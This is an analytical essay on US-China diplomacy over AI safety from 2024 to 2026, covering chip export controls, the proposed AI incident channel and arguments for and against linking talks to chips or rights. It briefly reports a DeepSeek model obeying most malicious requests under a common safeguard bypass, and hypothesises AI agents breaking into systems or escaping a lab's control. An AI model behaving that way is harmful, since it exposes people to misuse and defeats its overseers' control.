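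They also agreed in California to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts and wanted to discuss extreme risks. China relied more on diplomats, who complained about export controls, although US officials had said beforehand that their technology restrictions were not open to negotiation. Beijing did not publicly make further talks depend on changes to those controls. Even so, the two governments held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

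On 17 July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry put off a new round of talks on arms control and nonproliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's lead in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued. As in 2022, China had made talks depend on a separate dispute, but these talks covered the most dangerous weapons either side had.

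Four months later, with the dispute over arms sales unresolved, Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. Xi also listed four "red lines" for Washington there: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and China's right to development. Beijing sees American chip controls as a threat to the last of these. But Xi presented the red lines as rules for the whole relationship, and nothing public suggests that the nuclear statement depended on them.

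Beijing refused to discuss nuclear arms because of Taiwan, then made a nuclear promise while that dispute continued. One likely explanation is that the promise required little of Beijing. Probably neither government planned to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, and neither had to let anyone check that it kept the promise. Arms control talks could have led to requests for information about China's growing arsenal, so Beijing may have welcomed a reason to postpone them.

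### The H200 rule and the Beijing summit

Washington's first step in 2026 was to relax a chip control. In January the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, and began to review them case by case. Exporters had to show that American customers would not face shortages, have the chips tested in the United States, and keep them away from military users. They could ship no more than half as much computing power to China as to American buyers. When Trump announced the change in December 2025, he asked for 25 percent of the revenue.

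None of these terms required the Chinese government to do anything about AI safety. Washington wanted money, a secure supply and some control over who used the chips. If it had ever hoped to exchange the H200 for safety commitments, it did not ask for them when it offered the chip.

Beijing showed less interest in the offer than its years of complaints about export controls might suggest. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or some 750,000 chips in total. In July an American trade official said very few had reached China, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the Chinese are ordering few H200s because they want to build up their own chip industry. He has an interest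 in making American policy look successful, but China's blocking of the chips at customs fits his explanation.

Trump visited Beijing in May. According to Stan, the two governments discussed common safety standards for AI but signed nothing. The US trade representative said afterward that chip export controls had not come up. Chow (2026) writes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments did slightly better, agreeing to launch a new round of talks on AI safety.

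Press reports mentioned AI "guardrails", but the White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), did not mention AI. It listed two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, along with Chinese commitments on rare earths, an initial order for 200 Boeing aircraft, and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases. The omission makes it unlikely that the leaders settled on detailed guardrails, but it is weaker evidence that they agreed on nothing about AI. The fact sheet also left out tariffs, even though China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries would cut some of them (Fortune, 2026). In May, AI was one of several subjects at a summit mainly about trade, and neither government publicly attached a condition to it.

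### What the leaders announced in September

The two governments came closer to a practical arrangement on 20 September, when Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, and described this as a way to communicate rather than anything like a treaty.

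Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were outside the talks. Officials rarely separated AI safety from another issue so plainly in public during these years. By keeping chips out, Washington denied China an opening to bargain over them, but it also gave up the chance to offer them in return for Chinese safety measures.

AI was less separate from trade. Bessent and He Lifeng were also negotiating over tariffs, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua carried by China Daily, described the AI discussions as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. If the trade talks broke down, the people in charge of the AI talks might stop meeting, even if neither side wanted linkage.

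Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September. He urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's appeal complicates the picture of a cautious United States persuading a reluctant China, but it was general, and Stan reports that Beijing had dismissed a proposal from within the AI industry to slow down as fearmongering. Neither leader had offered to limit his own country's AI development in a way the other could check.

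The White House then announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The next exchange was to take place by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the news agency Yonhap lists what the White House announced in the same fact sheet:

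- lower tariffs on $30 billion of nonsensitive goods in each direction
- Chinese imports of at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028
- further work on American concerns about supplies of rare earths

The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The published terms don't make any item a condition for another. Officials may have traded one for another in private, but the announcements only list AI safety alongside trade.

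Trump had been more explicit about bargaining over Taiwan. He called arms sales to the island "a very good negotiating chip" with China, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), an American conservative think tank. In early September a White House review was still holding up an arms package worth more than $14 billion. But there is no evidence that he was withholding the weapons to get an AI agreement. He wanted many other things from Beijing, including soybean purchases and rare earths.

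### The November chip rule

On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centers abroad without buying the chips. The new rule requires overseas data centers with customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users before getting advanced American chips. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

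The rule could have a large effect. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that rented overseas data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports these estimates and says much will depend on enforcement.

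Bessent had pushed for the rule for months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. Trump's efforts to improve relations with Xi slowed it, as did advisers skeptical of economic pressure on Beijing. Bessent won only hours before the president left for Asia, after a spying scandal at Nvidia strengthened the case for action. The Mint article *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* adds that Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it.

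The earlier delay suggests that Trump's team sometimes held back on chip controls to protect relations with China, though the evidence comes largely from unnamed sources. Trump told reporters that one view in his team was "you don't want to insult China" and that he could not call either view wrong. He was weighing chip controls against the relationship as a whole, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he was offering restraint in return for Chinese steps on AI safety.

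American officials said before the summit that export controls were not up for negotiation. Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent saw work with Beijing on AI risks as a priority but would not weaken chip controls to get it. On this account, Bessent was keeping the two issues separate and expected Beijing to do the same.

China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between Trump and Xi, by which it meant the trade truce, and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. It did not threaten to leave the AI talks. It also passed up its first good chance to retaliate on 24 November, when it extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Companies use these minerals in chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that China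 was being patient while Washington decided what to do but still had many options.

### Shenzhen

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Pacific economies. Outlook India noted that the White House had published no account of the meeting, so most of the details came from the Chinese side. According to Beijing, the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", and Trump welcomed cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence.

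Xi told Trump that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations. Separately, he called for closer coordination on AI to prevent safety risks and keep the technology under human control (The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan*, 2026). The Taiwan warning covered the whole relationship, including AI talks, so Xi left himself room to suspend them, though he did not say he would. Beijing's summary did not explain what the right thing was or mention American arms sales (Hindustan Times, *Xi warns US of major setbacks in ties*).

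China's earlier suspensions of climate and arms control talks both followed American actions over Taiwan, not chip rules, which suggests that Taiwan could also put the AI talks at risk. If Trump releases the $14 billion arms package, Beijing will have to decide whether to suspend them too. Its calm response to the November chip rule does not settle what it would do, because Taiwan matters to it in a different way.

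The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without a person involved. He added that this would not affect the two countries' competition over the technology, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he defended the new chip restrictions, but he did not present either the agreement or the restrictions as conditional on the other.

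The promise would cover much more than the one Xi and Biden made in Lima in 2024, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. The evidence for it is also weaker, because it comes from an American official's television interview, whereas both governments published the Lima commitment. In press summaries of the Chinese account, Xi asks for human control of AI in general, with no mention of military operations. Neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much a human must do, or how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

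### Whether the incident channel works

The AI incident channel was still not operational three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to several people familiar with the talks cited by Daily Sabah. They did not say what was causing the delay. Until then, senior officials had mostly contacted each other directly. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is running.

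The delay may be due more to unfinished work than to any trade dispute. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in October that both countries first needed rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thought a likely reason for notification would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

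Triolo thought such a channel could stay useful when relations were tense, as long as it protected sensitive information. That is difficult even between governments that want to cooperate, because a country that reports an accident may reveal what its systems can do or which of its networks are weak. A delay over such disclosures would come from the AI talks themselves, but to outsiders it would look the same as a government holding out for a concession on chips.

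Other parts of the September announcement progressed at different rates. The table draws on Daily Sabah, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

| September announcement | What had happened by early December |
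|---|---|
| AI dialogue to meet again by November | Officials had planned talks around the Shenzhen summit, and the two leaders discussed AI there |
| AI incident channel | Not working as of 16 November |
| Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way | The Board of Trade held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November |
| Return of rare-earth shipments to appropriate levels | Shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025 |
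| Faster work on military crisis communications | Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November |

Neither government publicly complained that it was giving more on AI safety than it was getting on trade, as one might have if AI safety had been part of a package deal. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that Beijing had learned to preserve its leverage by keeping its promises step by step. He was describing the broader bargaining with Washington, in which farm purchases and minerals were still unresolved, and did not mention the AI channel.

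The Chinese and American armed forces can evidently keep meeting during a technology dispute. Their talks on safety at sea, which Beijing had earlier cancelled over Pelosi's visit, took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, as the new chip rule was taking effect. But a memorandum on preventing accidents was progressing slowly, partly because American officials disagreed with one another about it. Such divisions can delay an agreement even when a government has asked its rival for nothing.

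### Before the Miami meeting

In these years neither side has publicly asked the other to change its political system in return for AI talks, and the American government has not revived anything like Stimson's demand of July 1945. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that the United States was not trying to strangle China or change its regime. Washington was asking Beijing to release two Americans it considered wrongfully detained, but this was one of several demands, which also covered farm purchases and rare earths.

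Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. By July, American officials had cut back the wider agenda, leaving the summit largely as a backdrop for that meeting, according to sources quoted in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026). *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German site for investors, lists trade, AI regulation and Taiwan as possible subjects.

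Each country is also changing what it could bargain with. From 29 December, China will require export licenses for some walking robots and their parts and software. Limits on selected AI and biotechnology products will follow, according to a Reuters report cited in the German article. In Washington, members of Congress want to use the annual defense bill to increase oversight of chip licenses, track licensed chips and close loopholes in cloud computing, according to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*. If those measures become law, Trump will have less freedom to trade away chip controls, much as Kissinger could not bargain freely after Congress passed Jackson-Vanik.

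The trade truce that the two leaders extended in September expires on 10 January 2027. The White House announced the incident channel without setting a date for it.

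## The case for tying AI safety talks to chips, rights and security

By September 2026 the American officials running the AI talks were keeping chip controls out of them. Some experts outside government think the controls will decide whether the talks achieve anything. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wants Washington to tighten the controls until Beijing has a reason to want limits on AI. His colleague Sebastian Mallaby, who has debated him in public, would consider loosening them in return for a safety agreement. Others object to how the Chinese government uses AI, such as to watch its own citizens, and in 2023 a former British prime minister wanted China kept out of a safety summit for that reason.

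### Pressure first, agreement later

Shortly before Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, McGuire advised him in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* not to seek a safety agreement there. McGuire had led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council and had earlier worked on arms control with Russia. McGuire thought that if Trump did start a dialogue, he should limit it to safety and tighten export controls while keeping them off the agenda.

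McGuire accepts that the two countries share a danger, since a terrorist who used an AI model to make a biological weapon could kill people in both. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States. He put China's lag at eight months and said its leaders believe they can close the gap. As long as they believe that, he argued, they will refuse any limit that would keep them behind. If they did sign one, they would probably break it, because Washington could not verify their compliance and they do not fear how it would respond.

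He saw three ways to change their minds. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope it acted in good faith. It could keep its current policy and wait for an AI disaster bad enough to frighten Beijing. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", the option he chose, by closing off the ways Chinese companies still get American computing power: buying the chips that Washington permits, smuggling others, renting computers abroad, and making chips with American tools. He estimated that this could extend the lead to eighteen or twenty-four months, because China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026 and could not easily replace what it lost.

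In the last step of his argument, McGuire says that Chinese leaders facing a wide and growing gap would come to see American AI as a grave threat to their security, and would want an agreement even if it restrained American AI only modestly. They would also comply with it, fearing that Washington would use its better models to help catch and punish cheating. McGuire does not explain how a better model would find a hidden data center, though he thinks nobody could verify an agreement today.

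McGuire wants to make the lack of an agreement more painful for China, so that a deal looks better by comparison. Byrnes hoped in 1945 that the bomb would work on the Soviets in much the same way, without an explicit threat. McGuire's approach is not quite linkage, because he does not offer to lift the controls if China accepts safety commitments.

### Arms control and the missing crisis

McGuire traces Beijing's reluctance to its view of arms control. He writes that leading strategists in China's armed forces describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to Moscow's decline. He expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI the same way. He takes the Chinese complaints about export controls at the 2024 talks in Geneva as a sign that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology.

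The complaints are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a government can worry about AI accidents and still use a rare meeting to protest against rules that hurt its companies. The strategists' reading of Soviet history is better evidence, but it also gives a reason to doubt his remedy. People who think Moscow declined because it made concessions to a rival are unlikely to make concessions just because their own rival has become stronger.

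McGuire also argues that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which he thinks gave American and Soviet leaders a visceral sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe. He writes that nuclear negotiations between the two countries had produced nothing substantive before October 1962, and that nine months later they had agreed on the hotline and the test ban.

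That slightly overstates the change. The United States and the Soviet Union approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, and in 1959 they signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions on the continent and lets each party inspect the others' stations. But neither agreement restricted what they did with their arsenals at home, and the fear caused by the Cuban missile crisis probably helped them accept the test ban.

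An AI disaster might make China more careful at home without making it more willing to cooperate abroad. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks a major security incident could change China's approach to releasing its models for anyone to download. But based on its conduct over COVID-19, she expects China would close itself off rather than share what had happened.

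### Whether a bigger lead brings a rival to terms

The atomic record fits McGuire's argument poorly. The United States had its greatest lead between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the bomb, but Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan and built its own. After the Soviet Union backed down in the Cuban missile crisis, its deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, warned John McCloy, once Stimson's assistant, that the Americans would never be able to do this to them again. Moscow then greatly expanded its missile force, and it signed its first agreement limiting the number of strategic missiles in 1972, after it had largely caught up.

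McGuire could reply that Soviet leaders correctly expected to close the gap. His plan works only if Chinese leaders stop expecting to catch up, so it depends heavily on how much the controls slow China down.

Mallaby and McGuire agree that Chinese models are months behind American ones, not years. Mallaby concludes that chip controls have not stopped China from building powerful AI. In their podcast debate for the Council on Foreign Relations, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026), McGuire answered that staying six months behind gets more expensive as leading models need more chips. He said that even on generous assumptions, Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year. He added that Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's, and that Huawei's own plans implied it would be seventeen times worse in two years.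 He thought that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough chips to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

Other writers doubt that the shortage will matter so much. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* says that GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, has similar coding ability despite relying entirely on Chinese chips. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that the controls only delay China's catching up. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that hardware controls alone will not keep China from developing advanced AI.

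Nobody can observe how far behind China would be without the controls, so a lag of six or eight months cannot show whether they work. Executives of Chinese AI companies have said they are short of chips because of export controls, which is good evidence that the controls slow them down. But McGuire's argument also requires Chinese leaders to conclude that they cannot catch up, and they have little reason to while their companies keep releasing models only months behind American ones.

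Chinese companies can also keep up by copying. In distillation, a developer sends very many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. McGuire conceded in the debate that distillation becomes more valuable to the follower as the leader's models improve. He saw this as a reason to tighten the other restrictions, though it also means that each American advance gives China a better model to copy.

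### What the leader would do with its lead

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reached a similar policy by a partly different argument. Its memo of 14 May, *2028* (2026), proposed tighter chip controls and action against distillation to secure a lead of twelve to twenty-four months. The company said it supports safety dialogue with Chinese experts and that such talks have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage.

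McGuire focuses mainly on how a lead would affect Beijing, while Anthropic also considered how a close race affects both countries. The company argued that if Chinese models are level with American ones, developers on each side will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It added that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. American government testers found that when they used a common trick to get around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

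The argument about haste is plausible. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American laboratories to slow development, and the Trump administration refused, partly because China was not slowing down. But a lead allows more caution only if the leader uses it that way. In the memo's hopeful scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing and American laboratories still compete with one another, but nothing requires them to use any of those months for safety.

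Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy because it competes with the laboratories whose chip supply it wants to cut off. That does not make its argument wrong, but *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, also accuses the company of being confident in opinions that it has not grounded in fact.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also thinks the lead helps. In May, according to Domino Theory, he told CNBC that he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were this far ahead. But he did not say how much of the lead he attributed to export controls, and his government had relaxed the rule on Nvidia's H200 chip a few months earlier. His remark is at least as much about Washington's willingness to talk as Beijing's, since the country that is ahead may find it easier to talk when it feels secure.

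Paul Triolo, a consultant, thinks pressure could damage the talks it is meant to help. He complained that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety work would survive the diplomatic consequences of harsher controls. He added that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition would make technical talks harder. Chinese engineers may indeed be less willing to discuss accident reports with people who accuse them of theft.

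Tighter controls might also push Chinese companies closer to the state. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that companies short of resources have more reason to align with the government's priorities. If so, pressure could weaken the people in China most able to argue for caution on other grounds.

Triolo's warning got a first, limited test in November 2026. On 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, even as they competed for supremacy. Six days later Washington issued the rule on overseas data centers that he had pushed for, which partly closed one of McGuire's loopholes. Beijing protested but kept talking, which is evidence against the idea that any tightening will end the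 dialogue. But GZERO Media says Washington calibrated the rule to avoid antagonizing China too much, so it fell far short of maximum pressure. The incident channel was also still not running, so the talks had produced little that China could spoil by leaving.

### Chips in return for safety

Mallaby, a financial journalist, once agreed with McGuire and supported the chip controls in a newspaper essay in January 2023. He changed his mind after writing a book on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and spending eight days in China to promote it. Former Biden officials had led him to expect that people there did not care about AI safety, but in about thirty conversations they often raised it before he did.

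Mallaby claims little for this evidence. His book's translator warned him that an elite was discussing safety while the Communist Party mainly wanted to accelerate. He does have some independent support from the research group Concordia AI, which found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review. However, researchers do not set China's policy, and their government may still refuse limits they would welcome.

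In a May 2026 interview with The Wire China, Mallaby described a deal in which each government would review its own companies' models before release, much as American regulators review new medicines. Neither government would let companies publish the weights of dangerous models. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can strip out its safeguards. Mallaby thought that if Washington and Beijing agreed, other countries would have to follow, because no other country has an independent supply of AI technology.

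He said that removing or loosening the chip controls to get this "would be a trade worth considering". He would not give them up unilaterally, and he thought talks could begin with the controls still in place. He also called the controls "an act of aggression" that could not help a dialogue.

Like the earlier invented example of an accord and chip licenses, his offer has each side give up something the other values more. Mallaby thinks the controls now do the United States little good, so it would lose little by relaxing them. McGuire thinks they keep the United States ahead, so relaxing them would sacrifice a great deal. Much of the disagreement over trading the controls therefore comes from disagreement over whether they slow China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sides with McGuire and rejects any exchange of chips for safety.

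McGuire asked in the debate why Washington should make any concessions. He said that no government wants a model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to build, so the two countries should be able to restrict such models while competing fiercely on everything else. He recalled that American and Soviet officials had quietly cooperated on the locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from setting off a nuclear weapon.

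Mallaby partly answers McGuire's objection. He thinks Beijing might restrict a powerful hacking model at home, where it could threaten the stability of Chinese networks, but still let companies export open versions that would disrupt Western networks. An offer of chips could then persuade China to accept limits on those exports, the part of the agreement it does not already want. McGuire's objection is harder to answer for biological weapons, which would threaten China as much as anyone.

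Mallaby also criticized the controls, arguing that by treating China as the main danger in 2022, the Biden administration gave up the chance to recruit it against terrorists and criminals. McGuire replied that his colleagues had considered managing AI jointly with China and judged it much riskier than a large American lead. They did not believe Beijing would cooperate in good faith, and feared that the United States would give away the technology and then lose.

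Mallaby answers the argument that China cannot be trusted by saying that Khrushchev was not reliable either, and that Washington made deals with Moscow anyway. He also concedes that a treaty would have trouble defining the uses of AI it bans, a difficulty that Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, put to him. Inspectors can tell a warhead from a power station, but the same AI model can find a flaw in a computer system for an owner who wants to fix it or a criminal who wants to break in.

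### The Chinese case against the controls

Beijing does not talk about making concessions to have the controls removed. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles published in October 2023, the Chinese government called for testing and human control of AI. In the same document, it opposed technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that obstruct other countries' AI development and disrupt supply chains. On this view, the controls are themselves a failure of governance, and Washington should lift them whether or not China does anything in return.

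Schaefer thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. She reports that Beijing has begun to call American bans on distillation an unfair trade practice and proof that Washington wants technological hegemony. A safety agreement reached while the controls remain could look to Beijing like a promise to stay in second place, much as Stimson's proposed halt in bomb production might have looked to Moscow.

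It would be harder to trade chips for AI safety commitments if Chinese leaders believe that Washington owes them the chips. They may then see looser export controls as correcting a wrong and feel no need to give anything in return. Washington allowed the H200 sales without asking for anything on safety, which gave them little reason to think otherwise. Beijing has been keeping those chips out, so it would probably be more interested in equipment for making advanced chips at home.

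*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) explores such bargains by simulation, with AI agents playing the governments, companies and other groups that a policy affects. Its running example is the 2022 American chip controls. Each agent gets its own evidence from the public record and can propose a deal to another, stating what it offers and what it needs in return.

Agents set up like this can agree to trade computing power for safety commitments, which illustrates how the two sides' wants might fit together but does not show that Washington or Beijing would accept the terms. Le and colleagues found that dividing the work among agents did not predict a policy's effects better than using a single model trained on the record. They also cite research showing that AI systems playing human roles agree with one another too readily, which is a serious fault in a simulated negotiation between rivals.

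### What Washington could take back

Suppose the two governments made the exchange and China then broke its promises. How much Washington could recover depends on what it had sold.

| What the United States offers | What it could withdraw | What China would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing in American data centers | Access, almost at once | The models it had already trained |
| Finished chips | Later shipments | Every chip delivered, for as long as it works |
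| Chipmaking equipment | Later shipments, spare parts and servicing | The machines, and the chips they go on making |

McGuire said in the debate that stopping chip exports would take a few years to have its full effect. Renting out computing power is a safer offer than selling chips because the provider can switch it off. When McGuire raised this, Mallaby asked whether anyone could cut off access without knowing which customers were Chinese. Washington wrote the November 2026 rule to restrict Chinese access, but the customer records it requires from overseas data centers would also make it easier to offer access and later withdraw it.

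Renting is safe for Washington because it could turn the machines off, but that also makes renting unattractive to Beijing, which would be building its AI industry on machines controlled by a rival. An American president could cut off access over Taiwan or trade even if China had kept every safety promise. China would then have the same complaint as a Soviet leader who allowed emigration to rise and still did not get normal tariffs.

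Selling chips in small batches, each after a review of China's conduct, would limit what either side could lose at once. This approach works best for promises that outsiders can check. If China agreed not to publish the weights of models above some level of danger, anyone could see a breach, but withholding the next batch of chips would not undo the release. A promise about what laboratories do in private would be much harder to police, and laboratories could use chips already in China to help break it.

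### Surveillance, military use and copied models

McGuire and Mallaby argue about what China would do in an agreement, but neither makes the talks depend on how China treats its citizens. Anthropic comes closer to Stimson's concerns of July 1945. Its memo describes how state security agencies in Xinjiang, the western region where Beijing has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale, combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring. The company fears that better AI would let a government repress people with fewer human enforcers.

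Yet Anthropic, which gives this as a reason for the United States to stay ahead, still supports safety talks with Chinese experts and does not ask Beijing to dismantle anything in Xinjiang first. American law takes a similar approach. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted sales to 28 Chinese organizations that it said were implicated in repression there, including the AI company SenseTime and the camera maker Hikvision, but the rule does not affect whether governments meet. Hikvision was also one of the companies Mallaby visited on his trip, and anyone negotiating his exchange would have to decide whether such buyers should benefit from it.

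People concerned about military use have likewise argued more about chips than about talks. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, worries that Washington is giving up long-term technological advantage for short-term calm. China would be unlikely to accept a demand to keep AI out of its armed forces, because the United States would not accept the same limit. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only area where both countries would give up the advantages of AI. The promise of human control over major military operations, which Bessent reported in November, goes somewhat further than McGuire expected, but it would still let both armies use AI for almost everything else.

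An end to model copying would be a more practical condition. OpenAI has told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees got around its restrictions to harvest its models' answers. Just Security reports Anthropic's claim that three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Beijing could order companies to stop using false accounts without changing its political system, and American developers could partly monitor whether they complied. But the companies making these accusations are competitors of the Chinese laboratories, and China now disputes that distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is wrong at all. Anthropic asks Congress to make distillation attacks clearly illegal and does not propose withholding safety talks until they end.

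Most bills in Congress also set no terms for a dialogue. The Chip Security Act aims to stop companies from diverting American chips to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a measure against distillation in 2026. Senator Josh Hawley went further in January 2025 with a bill to bar Americans from AI research in China or with Chinese companies, which would end a form of cooperation instead of setting conditions for it. Beijing, by contrast, has suspended talks over American conduct on Taiwan.

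### When governments did refuse

The dispute before the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, was more directly about whether to talk to China. Liz Truss, prime minister the year before, urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security, and that Britain should work with its allies. Sunak answered that any serious AI strategy required at least trying to engage every leading AI power.

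China attended and signed a declaration with the United States, Britain and others that recognized the potential for catastrophic harm from advanced AI. China was not included in a narrower arrangement for testing new models. The declaration was not binding, so it is not evidence that Sunak's approach made AI safer. But under Truss's approach China would not have signed even that, and she did not say what China could do to earn an invitation.

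The United States has already tried a rule of this kind in space. In 2011 Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman and longtime critic of China's human rights record, put a clause in a spending law that barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending their funds on bilateral cooperation with China. Congress has kept renewing the clause, known as the Wolf Amendment. Later versions allow an exception if the agency certifies that the work carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations.

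That last clause is a real rights condition, but it covers only the people taking part, not China's conduct as a whole. NASA has used the exception for limited exchanges, including one about China's 2019 landing on the far side of the Moon. China built its own space station anyway, and nothing suggests that the ban improved its treatment of prisoners or minorities. A government that can do the work alone has little reason to change its politics to join another country's program, and China is much closer to the United States in AI than it was in space in 2011.

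A similar law on AI talks might also conflict with the president's powers. Congress's auditors found that the White House science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 to take part in meetings with Chinese officials in May 2011. But the Justice Department held that Congress could not use the clause to stop the president's representatives from conducting diplomacy.

Rights matter to AI safety most directly when an accident happens. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new disease. That lost time in which others might have acted on his warning. An engineer who saw an AI agent escape a Chinese laboratory's control might also stay silent for fear of punishment. Beijing would then have nothing to send through an incident channel, even if it meant to keep its promise to report accidents. Washington could ask China to give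 legal protection to engineers who report such accidents, and offer the same protection to its own. This request would be narrower than Stimson's demand for a free press before sharing the bomb, because it would cover only a few thousand people and one kind of speech.

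## The case for AI safety talks without outside conditions

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejected trading chips for safety as firmly as McGuire did, and thought a grand bargain to calm the whole AI rivalry was neither realistic nor desirable. But he wanted Trump and Xi, who met in Beijing the day after the article was published, to start narrow talks on how to test AI models for extreme risks. He believed each country needed such tests for its own protection, so neither needed a concession from the other to take part.

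This is compartmentalization, and it needs little trust. If each side decides what to tell the other, a dishonest partner can waste an American delegation's time but cannot take much from it. A government risks more when it moves first, for instance by handing over a testing method, giving a rival access to a model, or pausing its own work before the rival has done anything similar.

### Talks that are not a negotiation

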